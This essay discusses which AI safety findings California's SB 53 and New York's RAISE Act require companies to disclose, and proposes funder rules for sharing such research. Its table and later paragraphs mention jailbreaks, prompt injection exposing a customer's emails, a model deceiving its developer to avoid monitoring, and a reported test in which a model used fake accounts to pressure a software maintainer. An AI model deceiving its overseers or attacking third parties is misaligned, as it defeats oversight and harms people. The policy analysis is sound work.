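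Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury caused by theft of model weights or loss of control over a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The public cannot obtain the reports through California's public records law and will see only an annual summary that does not identify the companies.

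New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. Like that law, the Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but it gives them only 72 hours to report an incident.

Both states allow companies to protect trade secrets. Under SB 53, a developer may remove whatever is "necessary to protect the frontier developer's trade secrets" from the documents it publishes. It may also remove information to protect cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each removal as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

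The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 let companies make "appropriate redactions" to their safety documents, including those needed to "protect trade secrets". But the state's attorney general could ask to see a document with only the redactions that federal law required. Later amendments replaced much of this text with provisions modelled on California's, and companies can still redact trade secrets.

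In both states the company initially decides what counts as a trade secret. It must explain any redaction, so readers at least learn that something is missing. But the laws mostly require summaries, so a company can leave out the method, the test data and the prompts without redacting anything. This may limit disclosure more than trade secrets do.

### Findings that the laws do not cover

The table shows how the two laws would apply to findings that a large AI company might make about its own frontier model, assuming that New York's definition of an incident follows California's.

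| Finding | Does the company have to disclose it? | What the public would see |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release show that the model gives some help with biological weapons | Yes, in its summary of catastrophic risks | A summary, possibly with redactions |
| After release, staff find a jailbreak that unlocks such help, but nobody has used it | Probably not as an incident, since no harm has occurred | Nothing, unless the company includes it in a later risk assessment |
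| During ordinary use, the model deceives the company to avoid monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Yes, to the state | At most an anonymous entry in an annual summary |
| The model does the same in a test designed to provoke it | Not as an incident | Nothing, unless it forms part of a published risk assessment |
| A prompt injection makes the model reveal one customer's emails | No | Nothing |
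| A new defence stops far more attacks than any published method | No | Nothing |
| A comparison shows that a competitor's model resists attacks better | No | Nothing |

Other laws may require disclosure in some of these cases. For example, if a prompt injection exposes personal data, the company may have to notify the people affected. But a notice that their data leaked contains much less information than another developer needs to prevent the same attack.

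Some of the cases described earlier would also have been outside these laws. Preamble discovered prompt injection in GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained with roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, about 1/300 of SB 53's threshold. Preamble had not developed the model either, so it would have had no duty to report the discovery. DeepMind's reported refusal to publish unflattering comparisons of Gemini would be lawful as long as the company included the required catastrophic-risk results in its own reports.

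It is less clear whether SB 53 would have required a report on the UK test in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. The law covers a model that deceives its own developer, but the fake accounts in the test were meant to pressure the project's maintainer. The attack was a serious AI security finding, but it probably would not have been reportable unless it had caused death, injury or catastrophic damage.

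These gaps are partly deliberate. A law that made companies publish every successful jailbreak would help attackers and produce thousands of trivial reports. Leaving out defences is harder to justify on safety grounds, because other developers could use a better defence to protect their own customers. But requiring companies to share their defences for free would reduce their incentive to pay for the research. The laws let companies publish a defence, patent it or keep it secret.

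### Would the life-science model work for AI safety?

The Bermuda Principles encouraged rapid release, which suits gene sequences because they rarely give anyone an immediate way to cause harm and laboratories can correct mistakes later. But criminals can use a working attack before companies have repaired their products. In the earlier example of a jailbreak that affected four companies, publishing the full attack on day 0 would have exposed one company's customers for 20 days and the other three companies' customers for 40.

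Funders could still set a deadline that leaves companies time to fix the flaw. A grant might require researchers to warn every affected company at once and publish a general description after 90 days. The funder could allow an extension for a specific danger but not for a patent application, since drafting one takes only about two weeks. Researchers could withhold the exact prompts for longer, or permanently if the prompts would help someone make a weapon.

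Many AI security findings contain no working attack and could follow a rule closer to the Bermuda Principles. Examples include testing software, working defences and comparisons of models' failure rates. Most of these would suit immediate release. A failed defence is harder to classify because a full account may show attackers how to defeat it. If a company already uses the defence, researchers should warn the company before publishing the details.

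NIH's 2023 policy is a better model for sharing unfavourable results because it sets a deadline at the end of the grant. A similar rule would suit the projects that AISI funds directly, which it recommends should last only four to six months. Peer review could easily take longer than that, but researchers could deposit the results of all planned tests when the grant ends, giving the funder a record of the tests that didn't work.

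Such a repository could restrict access to sensitive material, as NIH's dbGaP database does by requiring scientists to apply for sensitive genetic data. An AI safety repository could publish test software and failure rates while limiting attack prompts to approved researchers and affected developers. Someone independent of the companies would have to approve applications, because a company could otherwise cite the danger of misuse to exclude its critics.

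The DuPont agreements, which NIH negotiated for all its grantees at once, may be the most useful precedent for research on companies' models. AISI could seek similar agreements with AI companies, giving its grantees a standard right to publish after a company repairs the problem they found. AISI has some influence because it has priority access to leading models and several AI companies help fund its grants. But companies can refuse access, as Anthropic reportedly did with its latest model in September 2026, and agreeing would mean giving up some control over their reputations.

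Funders outside the US government also have more control over patents than the Bayh-Dole Act gave NIH. ARIA or a private foundation could require grantees to promise not to enforce their patents. Researchers could then file a patent application to stop competitors from claiming the invention, while everyone would remain free to use the defence.
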